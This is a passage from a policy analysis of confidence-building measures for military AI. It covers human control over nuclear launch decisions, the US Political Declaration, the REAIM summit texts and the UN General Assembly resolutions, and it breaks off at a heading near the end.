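Russia's delegate told the committee that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter mainly among themselves and as part of strategic stability in general. He called the initiative premature because states had no shared definition of AI or of human control. Without one, he argued, any declaration or commitment in this area would be speculative and open to many interpretations, according to UN Transcripts. The same argument applies to the Lima sentence, which leaves human control undefined. It shows that Russia, the successor to the state that built Perimeter, is unwilling for now to make the promise that Horowitz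 and Scharre proposed, but it does not show that Russia intends to automate its launch decisions.

China's position is less clear. RSIS reported that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers, and that Pakistan had objected that Mexico's draft neglected risks outside command systems and differences in how much nuclear powers disclose. A day before the committee vote, China had similarly argued, in explaining its opposition to the Japanese text, that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. If it took the same view of Mexico's draft, it would have found the request to publish doctrine hard to support even if it accepted human control, which is consistent with an abstention. Reaching Critical Will does not list Israel or North Korea among the delegations that explained their votes.

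### Who has joined, and what has happened since

The resolution attributes statements on human control to four of the nine nuclear-armed states: China and the United States, which made theirs in Lima, and Britain and France, which stated their own policy. The proposal was addressed to all nine, so this is a diluted version, and Russia's absence is the most serious gap. The Lima statement still has some value for China and the United States, because each has an interest in knowing that the other's missiles will not launch automatically on a false alarm, whatever Russia or North Korea does.

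Biden and Xi arranged no way to confirm compliance with the statement, and Sullivan declined to predict that further steps would follow. The Assembly had asked for published doctrine and an account of how each state puts it into practice. Publication would not prove what the software does, but it would give other governments something specific to ask about. The United States voted against the resolution that contained this request, and China abstained.

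Biden left office two months after the statement. When a reporter in Lima asked whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry it out, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." The principle nevertheless survived the change of government. The joint explanation of October 2025 committed the Trump administration to human control in the wider terms of 2022, and three days later the American delegate referred the committee to it as a statement of US policy. An administration that keeps to those wider terms could easily keep to the Lima statement too.

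In the joint explanation, Washington restated its own restraint but did not mention its 2024 statement with China. The explanation also criticised one unnamed nuclear power for a "significant and opaque build-up" of its arsenal, and the American delegate later made it clear that this meant China. The commitment has lasted as a policy, but the two rivals have done little to maintain it as a shared understanding.

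Neglect may matter more later than it does now. If better sensors and faster missiles made either government more afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike, it would be more tempted to adopt a dead hand, a system that can retaliate automatically if they are killed. The Lima statement would then rule out something that government wanted, and an unverified affirmation in a readout would do little to restrain it.

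The General Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. By early October 2026 the First Committee had not voted on a successor resolution, but in 2025 it did not reach its nuclear drafts until October 31. If Mexico reintroduces the text, an attempt by the United States or China to delete the paragraph about Lima would be much stronger evidence of retreat than another vote against the whole resolution.

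## What did the US Political Declaration take up?

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, during the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and issued a revised text that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. The revised text partly matches four measures on the baseline list: published policies, system cards, shared testing standards and official dialogue. But its ten main measures all concern how a state runs its own armed forces. The talks among endorsing states also appear to have stopped in 2025.

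### The ten measures

Governments that endorse the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* say they believe in ten measures, lettered A to J, and promise to implement them. The promise is not legally binding. In a commentary of the same title, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that it covers not only weapons but also software for payroll, recruitment, logistics and intelligence. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the Declaration. Chris Jenks was a legal adviser to the US Army.

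| Part of the text | What each state should do | Nearest baseline measure | What the proposal also asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Have its armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Published national policies | Publication |
| B | Take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep its use of AI lawful | None | |
| C | Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Published national policies | Naming the officials who approve worrisome capabilities |
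| D | Minimise unintended bias | None | |
| E | Have personnel take appropriate care | None | |
| F | Let its own defence personnel audit how systems are developed | System cards | Information for outsiders |
| G | Train users, including against trusting machines too much | System cards | A published account of that risk |
| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | System cards | Publication of those uses |
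| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Shared testing standards | Agreement or exchange between states |
| J | Install safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system | None | |
| Closing pledge | Announce its commitment and release "appropriate information" on implementation | Published national policies | Specific contents, such as testing procedures |
| Closing pledge | Continue discussions with other endorsers | Official and expert dialogue | Talks between scholars |

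An air force could carry out measures A to J in complete secrecy. Measure F, for instance, resembles a system card, but Steene and Jenks stress that it does not require that anyone outside a state's defence establishment be able to understand or audit its systems. Shoker and colleagues wanted system cards so that outsiders could make sense of an accident. Puscas suggested more openness about legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, but under measure B, states need only take steps such as conducting these reviews.

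Rivals may still benefit from measures they cannot observe. A well-tested autonomous ship that its crew can switch off is less likely to fire on a foreign vessel by mistake. Training under measure G should make users less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. These are worthwhile safety practices, but they fall short as CBMs because none of the ten measures directly changes what states know about one another.

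The Declaration's steps between states are in its six closing pledges. Besides the two in the table, endorsers promise to promote the measures to other countries and work together to refine or expand them. The reporting pledge is the closest to a traditional CBM, but each government decides what information is "appropriate". There is also no form or deadline, unlike for the yearly returns under the Biological Weapons Convention.

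The Declaration contains no hotline, no arrangement for sharing information about incidents and no rules for encounters between autonomous vehicles. It also omits the remaining proposals for AI developers, on watermarks, joint exercises and shared datasets.

### How the text changed

The February version had twelve statements, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* listed in full. The main differences from the November version are these:

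| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain human control of all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| National principles | "adopt, publish, and implement" | "adopt and implement" |
| Care by personnel | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment in this measure |
| Legal compliance | "effective steps" | "appropriate steps"; also consider using AI to protect civilians |
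| Development records | Auditable | Transparent to and auditable by defence personnel |
| Ability to deactivate a system | A design requirement | An example of a safeguard |
| Training | Understand a system's limits | Also reduce the risk of automation bias |
| Arms exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to them | No mention |

After the loss of the nuclear sentence, the loss of "publish" matters most for confidence-building. Horowitz and Scharre had wanted militaries to publicise their principles and testing procedures, and the February wording included part of that. In November the negotiators replaced it with a duty to adopt "these principles", meaning the Declaration's own. Since the Declaration is public, other states know what an endorser has agreed to, but they no longer learn how each government would state its principles in its own words. The new pledge to release information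 on implementation partly makes up for this.

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) judged the changes, apart from the nuclear one, to be either improvements or very minor. He welcomed the new references to transparency and automation bias. He mistakenly wrote that the revision had abandoned the commitment to continue discussions. The negotiators moved that commitment from the numbered statements to the closing pledges, and dropped only the plan to discuss exports.

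The revised text also gives governments more discretion. Some form of the word "appropriate" occurs in six of the ten measures, compared with four of the twelve earlier statements. Steene and Jenks defend the qualifier in the measure on testing, because a system whose failure could kill people needs stricter tests than one that handles accounts. That is reasonable engineering, but the qualifier makes the measure harder for another state to check, because the endorsing state decides which tests are appropriate.

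### The missing nuclear sentence

The February text included the wording on human control over nuclear weapons use that the United States, Britain and France had adopted in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* described this at the time as a central proposal. The word "nuclear" does not appear in the November text.

According to Depp, many of the states Washington was courting did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Bruun and colleagues give the same reason for the deletion in the 2025 edition of their yearbook chapter, but they cite Depp for it, so they are not a second source. Depp was then a researcher at CNAS, not a negotiator. Steene, who worked on the text, does not discuss the deletion in his commentary.

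The explanation is plausible. Austria and Malta both endorsed the revised Declaration, and in 2025 they co-sponsored resolution 80/23 on human control of nuclear command systems. They evidently did not object to human control itself.

Removing the sentence diluted the Declaration but made little practical difference. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France endorsed the revised text, and those three had already made the same commitment jointly. Depp recommended pursuing the commitment instead in the regular talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and Russia.

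Other nuclear-armed states have since made statements, which the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects. In a report for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has declared its support for the principle. The collection includes nothing from Israel or North Korea. These are separate national statements in different words, so they fall short of the agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed, but seven of the nine nuclear-armed governments now have some public position in favour of human involvement.

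### Who endorsed the Declaration?

No state besides the United States had publicly endorsed the February version by the autumn, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsers of the revised text. Depp counts 31, probably because he leaves out the United States. The number had reached 47 by the middle of the month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), from the Pentagon's news service. It was 54 by the March 2024 meeting in Washington and 58 at the end of that year, the latest count available.

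The revision coincided with a large gain in participation, though nobody knows how many of these states would have accepted the nuclear sentence if the United States had insisted on it. Most of the growth came early, with fifteen states joining in the first two weeks of November 2023 and only four between March and December 2024.

More than half of the endorsers were European when Depp wrote, but the U.S. State Department's (2023) list also includes Japan, Singapore, Morocco, Malawi, Liberia and Libya. Norway and the Philippines had not joined as of March 2024, and Depp thought American diplomats should approach them first because both cooperate closely with US forces.

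China and Russia never endorsed the Declaration, although some websites list China as a supporter. The mistake is easy to make because China did accept two similar-sounding texts. It endorsed the REAIM summit's call to action in The Hague, where the United States launched the Declaration, and it joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in the same week that Harris announced the 32 endorsers. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* made this distinction at the time. It also noted that Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list, and speculated that both stayed out because they were already using AI in war. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not endorse the Declaration either.

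These absences matter more for a CBM than the total of 58. The Declaration gives an American commander in the Taiwan Strait no new information for interpreting Chinese drones. It does give Chinese officials a public account of how the United States says it handles military AI, but they could have found most of it in existing Pentagon documents. Depp, who favoured the Declaration, conceded that talking only to states that already agree "does little to change behavior". Downs and his co-authors made a similar argument about shallow agreements. But under measure A, the armed forces of an endorser that had no policy on military AI would have had to adopt one.

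### What did the endorsers do?

The United States had promised to begin a regular dialogue in the first quarter of 2024, and the State Department held the first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), 161 people from 60 countries took part. Only 54 states had endorsed the declaration, so at least six of the countries taking part had not.

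The endorsers planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs, and divided most of the ten measures among the groups. The assurance group covered well-defined uses, testing, safeguards and human override. The accountability group covered training and auditable documentation, and the oversight group covered legal reviews, senior officials and bias. Bruun and colleagues report that the groups were to exchange technical knowledge, share good practice and develop technical standards.

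The working groups came closer to the baseline proposal on testing than the Declaration itself did. Measure I calls for each state to test its own systems, whereas experts in a working group could compare methods and perhaps agree on what counts as adequate testing. Bruun and colleagues describe the groups' tasks but do not mention a completed standard. Such a standard would also not have covered Russia and China, whose militaries' failures most worry Washington.

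There is little sign that the pledge to release information led governments to publish new policies. France published a strategy for AI in defence in 2019, Australia a method for ethical AI in 2020, NATO its principles in 2021 and Britain its own approach in 2022. All of these are policies of the kind on the baseline list, but they predate the Declaration. The Pentagon issued a new strategy on data and AI on 2 November 2023, the day after Harris's announcement, which is too soon for the endorsement to have prompted it.

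The talks seem to have ended after the change of administration in January 2025. Just Security, an American website on law and national security, reported that after the plenary and the creation of the working groups "the process stopped". In February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn described the Declaration's training and assistance work as "previously done" and suggested that the REAIM summits take over some of it. In their review of the diplomacy of 2025, Bruun and colleagues record no meeting under the Declaration and mention it only as one of the initiatives named in a UN report.

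None of these sources reports that the Trump administration formally withdrew its endorsement. The end of the meetings also does not show that the Pentagon stopped testing its systems or reviewing their legality, since its own rules required those practices. The dialogue did fail, and it was the clearest step between states that the endorsers had carried out together.

### Did the catalogs influence the text?

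Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the proposals, was in a position to influence the Declaration. He had co-written the 2020 and 2021 catalogs, and by early 2023 he directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, part of the same policy organisation in which Steene worked. There is less reason to think that Lauren Kahn, his co-author on the *Orbis* article, helped draft the Declaration. Depp cites her as a commentator on the revised text.

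Horowitz's post gave him an opportunity to promote his proposals, but it does not show that the drafters used them. Steene and Jenks credit officials at the Defense and State Departments and in allied governments, without naming Horowitz. They also trace several measures to older documents. Senior oversight, for example, reflects Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and updated it three weeks before the launch in The Hague.

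The measure on bias keeps the wording of its sources. The Pentagon's 2020 principles commit the department to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", and the February text repeated this almost word for word. The November text replaced "deliberate" with "proactive", the word in NATO's principles. Depp read the change as a sign that states wanted to correct bias before it caused harm. But negotiators, many of them from NATO countries, are at least as likely to have chosen a phrase their governments had already accepted.

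Even the sentence on nuclear weapons, which the *American Journal of International Law* note calls the Declaration's one significant innovation, came from the 2022 joint commitment. Washington had also received similar advice from more than one source. In January 2021, the same month CNAS published its catalog, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

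Sasha Baker, then the Pentagon's senior policy official, said that the Declaration built on more than a decade of American policy, according to Vergun. That policy had also shaped the proposals, since Paul Scharre had worked on both the original directive and the CNAS catalog. The catalog and the Declaration may therefore be similar because both drew on the same policy. Stronger evidence of influence would be the inclusion of proposals that went beyond existing Pentagon rules, such as markings for autonomous vehicles or an agreement on encounters at sea, but the drafters included none of them.

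The catalogs may have had more effect on the decision to offer American rules to other countries. Horowitz and Scharre had listed the promotion of norms and a code of conduct among their measures in January 2021, and later that year the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The timing is consistent with such an effect, but the United States had another reason to make the offer, because it opposed the binding treaty that many states in those talks wanted and a voluntary text gave it an alternative. Ousman Noor of the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration an attempt to "radically undermine" the effort to negotiate a treaty.

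## What did the REAIM summits keep and drop?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, have produced three outcome texts, none legally binding. The 2023 text does not mention confidence-building measures by name, the 2024 text encourages them in general terms, and the 2026 text lists four kinds. Only the 2024 text includes a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The number of endorsers fell in 2026. China endorsed only the 2023 text, and the United States endorsed only the 2023 and 2024 texts.

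### From good practice to a list of measures

At the first summit, in The Hague, REAIM (2023) issued a Call to Action of 25 paragraphs. Most record points the participants recognised or thought important, such as their inability to fully foresee the effects of military AI. The passage closest to a confidence-building measure promotes the exchange of good practices and lessons so that states better understand one another's policies. The participants also invited states to develop national strategies and principles, but did not ask them to publish these.

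The Seoul summit's text, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is better known as the Blueprint for Action. It encourages "trust and confidence building measures" but gives no example. RSIS (2025) considered the Blueprint an improvement on the Call to Action and said its points on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance could be important for later norms.

In A Coruña in February 2026, REAIM issued the Pathways to Action, whose drafters declared that it was time to put the earlier principles into operation. The main differences between the three texts are these:

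| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMs | Not named; promotes exchange of good practice | Encouraged, with no examples | Four kinds listed |
| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
| National policies | Invites states to develop them | Stresses their importance | Asks states to share appropriate information about them |
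| Human role | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Also measures on human judgement and control over the use of force | AI should support, not replace, human judgement; involvement depends on context |
| Testing | Warns against adopting AI without enough of it | Commits endorsers to discuss testing procedures | Asks for testing, with each system tied to defined uses |
| Incident reporting | No mention | No mention | Included, as a national measure |
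| Future talks | Commitment to continue | Commitment to continue | No such commitment |

Much of the 2026 text resembles the US Political Declaration. The 2026 text calls for trained operators, legal reviews, audit trails and clear chains of command, all of which a state can arrange without telling its rivals anything. The measures between states are in a short section near the end, and the most important are in paragraph 23.

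### What paragraph 23 asks for

REAIM invites states to undertake CBMs "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". Most CBMs are voluntary anyway, so "on a voluntary basis" barely weakens what researchers proposed. But "as appropriate" lets each government judge which measures suit its circumstances, and it could decide that none do.

States are asked to share information on their policies, oversight arrangements, and methods for legal review and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security". A defence ministry could therefore publish its ethical principles but classify its procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Even where secrecy is not at stake, states are asked only for "appropriate information". The text is nevertheless more precise than the Political Declaration, whose endorsers promised to release information on implementation without specifying what information.

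The wording on joint activities is less guarded, with no exception for national security. It covers seminars, workshops, dialogue between regions and tabletop exercises. But the verb is "encouraging", so a government could meet the request by paying for someone else's workshop. It could also invite only its allies, which are the states least likely to misread it.

States need only be "exploring opportunities" for visits to facilities or centres of excellence, "where feasible and consistent with national security". Such visits are not on the baseline list, although inviting foreign observers has been a standard CBM since the Helsinki Final Act. Two governments that discussed a visit and decided it was not feasible would have complied. A centre of excellence is also more likely to teach or do research than to operate weapons, so a visitor might learn little about what the host has deployed.

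In the A Coruña text, the proposal for crisis hotlines became "considering crisis-communication arrangements". A country that endorses the text can comply by considering the idea and rejecting it. Researchers had proposed that rival governments open a line, but the text does not specify which governments should talk, which office would answer or how anyone would check that it did.

Paragraph 23 gets a mixed result on the questions that the UN's outer-space experts devised for telling a measure from a principle. It is fairly clear about what states might do, but it is addressed to all stakeholders "as applicable", sets no dates and provides no way for others to confirm that anything happened.

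States themselves had discussed stronger measures. The organisers held five regional consultations in 2025, which Afina (2026) summarised for UNIDIR in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*. She found that CBMs were a favoured topic in every region. Participants explored incident reporting modelled on practice in cyber security and shipping, third-party observation, red teaming, dataset evaluation, auditing and digital forensics. Some also wanted to keep AI-enabled systems out of zones around sensitive infrastructure, an idea similar to Horowitz and Scharre's suggestion to close certain areas to autonomous systems.

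Several of these ideas survive in the 2026 text as national measures. The text lists incident reporting with audit trails and documentation, as something a state maintains across a system's life, and digital forensics as an aid to accountability after an operation. The original incident proposal was meant to have states tell each other about accidents, but a state could adopt both measures without doing so. The 2026 text omits third-party observation, red teaming and the no-operation zones.

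The consultations also hint that some governments have little interest in letting outsiders examine their systems. In a tabletop exercise, participants divided votes among ten kinds of assurance that they might require when buying military AI. Independent third-party review received no Asia-Pacific votes for electronic warfare systems or surveillance swarms, but it received 16% of the European and North American votes for decision-support software. Afina cautions that the votes indicate priorities, not regional positions. The votes also concerned purchases from suppliers, and a buyer may prefer to check those systems itself.

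### Have endorsers carried any of this out?

The clearest examples of activity under paragraph 23 predate it. South Korea, France, Pakistan and Kenya hosted or co-hosted four of the consultations between May and August 2025, and Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands held the fifth in December. UNIDIR ran a tabletop exercise at each one. All six governments later endorsed the Pathways, so the text on joint exercises and dialogue partly describes what its main supporters were already doing. Continuing these meetings would be useful, but it would not show that the text had changed anyone's behaviour.

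At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR exchanged good practices on CBMs with researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing, who run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington (UNIDIR, 2026). The exchange involved Chinese experts in a subject that their government had declined to endorse in writing. But neither UNIDIR nor the university is a state, so the exchange does not count as an endorser carrying out the text. A published method of legal review, a visit between two rival armed forces or a new crisis line would be much better evidence of that, especially if the governments cited paragraph 23 as the reason.

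The evidence is stronger for the older request that states develop national policies. According to Afina, many of the African strategies addressing military AI appeared in 2024 and 2025, and participants credited the 2024 consultations with raising awareness. Other governments reported that the first two summit texts had informed their military guidelines and legal reviews of weapons. These are the participants' own accounts, given at meetings organised by REAIM's hosts, and some of the strategies might have appeared anyway. The baseline proposal also asked governments to publish their policies, and rivals can't learn anything from a strategy that isn't shared outside a ministry.

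### The nuclear sentence

The Seoul Blueprint states in paragraph 5 that humans should keep control of, and take part in, every step critical to informing or carrying out a decision on the use of nuclear weapons. It uses the wording that the United States, Britain and France adopted in 2022, which covers more than the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024. The Blueprint adds that this is without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably to reassure governments that want to abolish them.

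AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) summarised the Blueprint's sentence on human control as an agreement that humans should make the key decisions. The sentence was broader than that, but it was a weak commitment because the Blueprint invites stakeholders to "stress" or "affirm" points. Endorsers agreed that human control was crucial but did not explicitly promise to maintain it. Unlike General Assembly resolution 80/23 a year later, the Blueprint did not ask nuclear-armed states to publish their doctrine.

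The Pathways do not mention nuclear weapons or any other weapons of mass destruction. Because the Pathways say they build on the Blueprint, governments that endorsed the 2024 sentence have not withdrawn it. A government that first joined in 2026 has accepted that sentence only through the Pathways' reference to the Blueprint, if at all.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This does little to explain the loss of a voluntary sentence that three of those states had written, though it would explain why they resist a binding treaty. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, three permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed the Seoul text, presumably the same three that had adopted the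 formula in 2022.

States without nuclear weapons may have had more to do with it. Some Latin American governments said in the consultations that the Blueprint's nuclear wording could legitimise the weapons, which their region has long opposed and banned from its territory. Depp reported the same objection to the nuclear sentence in the first version of the Political Declaration. Participants from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on the subject, and described it as a "low hanging fruit" for dialogue and regional CBMs. Afina reports reactions to the 2024 text and does not explain how the next one was drafted, so this account is an inference.

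If the drafters removed the sentence to attract Latin American states, they had limited success. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, and only Chile, Ecuador and Panama are from that region. The number of endorsers of the Political Declaration rose sharply when American negotiators deleted its nuclear sentence, but REAIM lost endorsers after its organisers deleted theirs. Other causes must therefore have outweighed any gain from the REAIM deletion.

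### The Global Commission's five recommendations

At the 2023 summit, the Dutch government launched a Global Commission on REAIM to give states and industry concrete recommendations. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The seventeen other commissioners included Michael Horowitz, who had co-written two of the catalogs and also sat on the drafting committee. The Commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) contains three guiding principles and five core recommendations.

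Governments are very unlikely to have overlooked the report. Ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented while the Commission was working on it, and all six countries later endorsed the Pathways. That text "takes note" of the report and its recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a document without accepting it.

RSIS concluded that the Pathways generally incorporated the three principles but only two of the five recommendations. Comparing its descriptions of the five with the official text gives a slightly less tidy result:

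| Core recommendation | RSIS's verdict | Closest wording in the Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Included | Uphold applicable law; design systems responsibly from the start |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life | Included | Ensure accountability, but only "encourage" clear chains of command and a national focal point |
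| Conclude a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use | Absent | None |
| Establish a permanent dialogue mechanism | Absent | Occasional seminars, workshops and dialogue between regions |
| Develop a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge | Absent | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts |

The first recommendation matches well, though it required the least of governments, since international law already binds them. The second is a partial match, because a policy that guarantees human responsibility is stronger than a text that encourages governments to clarify who is in command. RSIS is a little too strict on the fifth, because regional hubs could do much of what a central network would do. One could therefore count one recommendation as adopted, two as diluted and two as dropped. This count differs from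 RSIS's in how it treats partial matches, and both leave out the nuclear agreement and the permanent dialogue.

RSIS attributes the absence of the dialogue mechanism and the expert network to cost, since governments are wary of new bodies they would have to staff and fund. Delegates at UNIDIR's 2024 workshop showed a similar reluctance when they gave a new UN expert group the lowest score for acceptability.

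The Commission had asked for more on nuclear weapons than the earlier researchers did. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an agreement without insisting on a treaty. But in the autumn of 2025, Horowitz told a UN side event that states needed a legally binding instrument, according to *Responsible by Design*, an account of the event on the website of HCSS, the Commission's secretariat. If the A Coruña drafters had repeated the Seoul sentence, they would have kept much of the substance of the 2021 idea but still not met the Commission's request.

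### Who endorsed the texts

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing states | More than 50 or more than 60 | 61 | 35 on the day; 40 by 26 February; 45 on a later Spanish list |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |

Sources differ on how many countries endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) announced that more than 60 had done so that day, whereas RSIS counts more than 50. Courthouse News reported at the time that another twenty states had attended without signing.

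The second summit's text had 61 supporters, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024), a Reuters report published by Dawn, puts the number of governments represented at 96, so a little under two-thirds endorsed the text.

At A Coruña, 35 of 85 states (41%) backed the declaration, according to another Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). Ten more joined afterwards. The number of states backing the declaration fell by 26 from Seoul based on the totals announced at the time, or by 16 based on the Spanish ministry's undated list, which includes the ten that joined later.

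### Why support fell

Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS also cites this tension, including American interest in annexing Greenland, and adds that the organisers lost momentum when the summit, originally planned for the second half of 2025, was delayed. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not.

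Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process and wrote the UNIDIR report, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, a reason that bears more directly on CBMs. If she is right, the added detail reduced support for the text, as Downs and his co-authors would have predicted for a deeper agreement. But the qualifiers in paragraph 23 allow a government to endorse it and do almost nothing, so those governments must have been uncomfortable with fairly small demands, or with what they feared might follow.

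Procedure also had some effect. At the consultations, governments said approval went through several ministries, and a few had first seen the 2024 text at the summit. Others felt unable to endorse an international document before they had a national policy. Slow approval could explain some of the ten late endorsements but not the whole decline, because South Korea had already announced 61 endorsers two days after its summit closed.

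Observers have also blamed competition from the United Nations. RSIS rejects this explanation because REAIM's two founders also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI (79/239 and 80/58). The sponsors may well see the two forums as complementary, but other governments may not. Afina found that a significant number of states, across regions, doubted that such deliberations belonged outside the UN. Some said they had to choose where to send their few diplomats and experts. She also found that many governments that refused to endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, so refusal did not necessarily mean a lack of interest.

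None of this fully explains the American and Chinese decisions. The United States is unlikely to have objected to the text itself, since much of it repeats what Washington had promoted in the Political Declaration. The Trump administration's 2025 objection to UN control over AI does not apply to REAIM, which is not a UN body. The change of government and the quarrel with Europe are more plausible causes.

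China's delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapons should always remain under human control and that countries should support the UN's role, according to an official readout translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same article summarises the argument of Jin Liang, a *Beijing Daily* reporter, that China distrusted vague principles such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would entrench Western countries' lead. Jin thought the United States wanted to protect its own lead and its freedom to deploy new systems, and that both governments saw little value in signing commitments that nobody could verify.

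These are a journalist's arguments, not the stated position of either government. The argument about vagueness is also hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of an even vaguer text in 2023.

Without these two powers, paragraph 23 covers few pairs of rivals. The Spanish list includes Ukraine but not Russia, South Korea but not North Korea, and Japan and the Philippines but not China. Greece and Turkey, whose aircraft have often confronted each other over the Aegean, are an exception. Pakistan has endorsed considering crisis communication and could propose an arrangement to India, but India, which is not on the list, has not agreed even to consider one.

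## Do the UN resolutions count as adoption?

The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of the REAIM summits, also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states can vote. The Assembly adopted their first resolution on the subject, 79/239, in December 2024 and their second, 80/58, in December 2025. The resolutions led to a report by the secretary-general and a three-day meeting in Geneva. Neither resolution set up a hotline or a system for sharing incidents. They count as a diluted form of one baseline proposal, official dialogue, because the researchers had proposed talks.

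### What the Assembly can require

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can recommend almost anything to governments but cannot order them to do it. It does have authority over the UN's own work, including setting its agenda, approving its budget and instructing the secretary-general. Its resolutions can also have an indirect legal effect, because they may sometimes help to show that a rule of customary law exists, as the International Court of Justice wrote in 1996. But a decision to hold a meeting contains no rule that could become law.

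The numbered "operative" paragraphs of a resolution set out what the Assembly wants done, and the verb that opens each one usually indicates how firmly. The nine paragraphs of 79/239, in the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), divide like this:

| Paragraphs | Verb | Content | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Affirms | International law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle | Nobody has to do anything new |
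| 2 and 3 | Encourages | Address the opportunities and challenges; keep assessing the implications, including through dialogue | States, if they wish |
| 4 | Encourages | Share knowledge and raise awareness, for example through a series of exchanges | UN bodies, if donors pay |
| 5 | Encourages | Convene exchanges on responsible use | States, if they wish |
| 6 | Resolves, calls upon | Help developing countries by sharing knowledge and good practice | States, voluntarily |
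| 7 and 8 | Requests | Collect views and write a report | Secretary-general |
| 9 | Decides | Put the subject on the agenda of the next session | The Assembly |

The only firm results were therefore a report and an agenda item. The phrase "confidence-building" does not appear in the resolution, although the preamble lists miscalculation and escalation among the risks of military AI, and researchers had proposed CBMs to reduce those risks. The closest thing to a remedy is the sharing of good practice, which paragraph 6 treats as assistance to developing countries, whereas the baseline proposals were mostly about information shared between rivals.

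The new decisions in resolution 80/58 are in paragraphs 9 and 10, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) quotes on its page for the Geneva meeting. The Assembly decided to convene three days of "informal exchanges" in 2026 for states to discuss the conclusions of the secretary-general's report, existing proposals for norms, and next steps. The exchanges were to be open to all states and to academics, companies and campaigners. UNODA was to send the First Committee a "written factual summary" afterwards. Neither paragraph required the participants to agree on anything.

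This was still firmer than the year before, when the Assembly had only encouraged others to hold such exchanges. It was also cheap. Before the committee voted, an official read out the extra cost, about $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents.

Paragraph 9 does not name CBMs either. They came within the scope of the meeting through the secretary-general's report.

### The secretary-general's report

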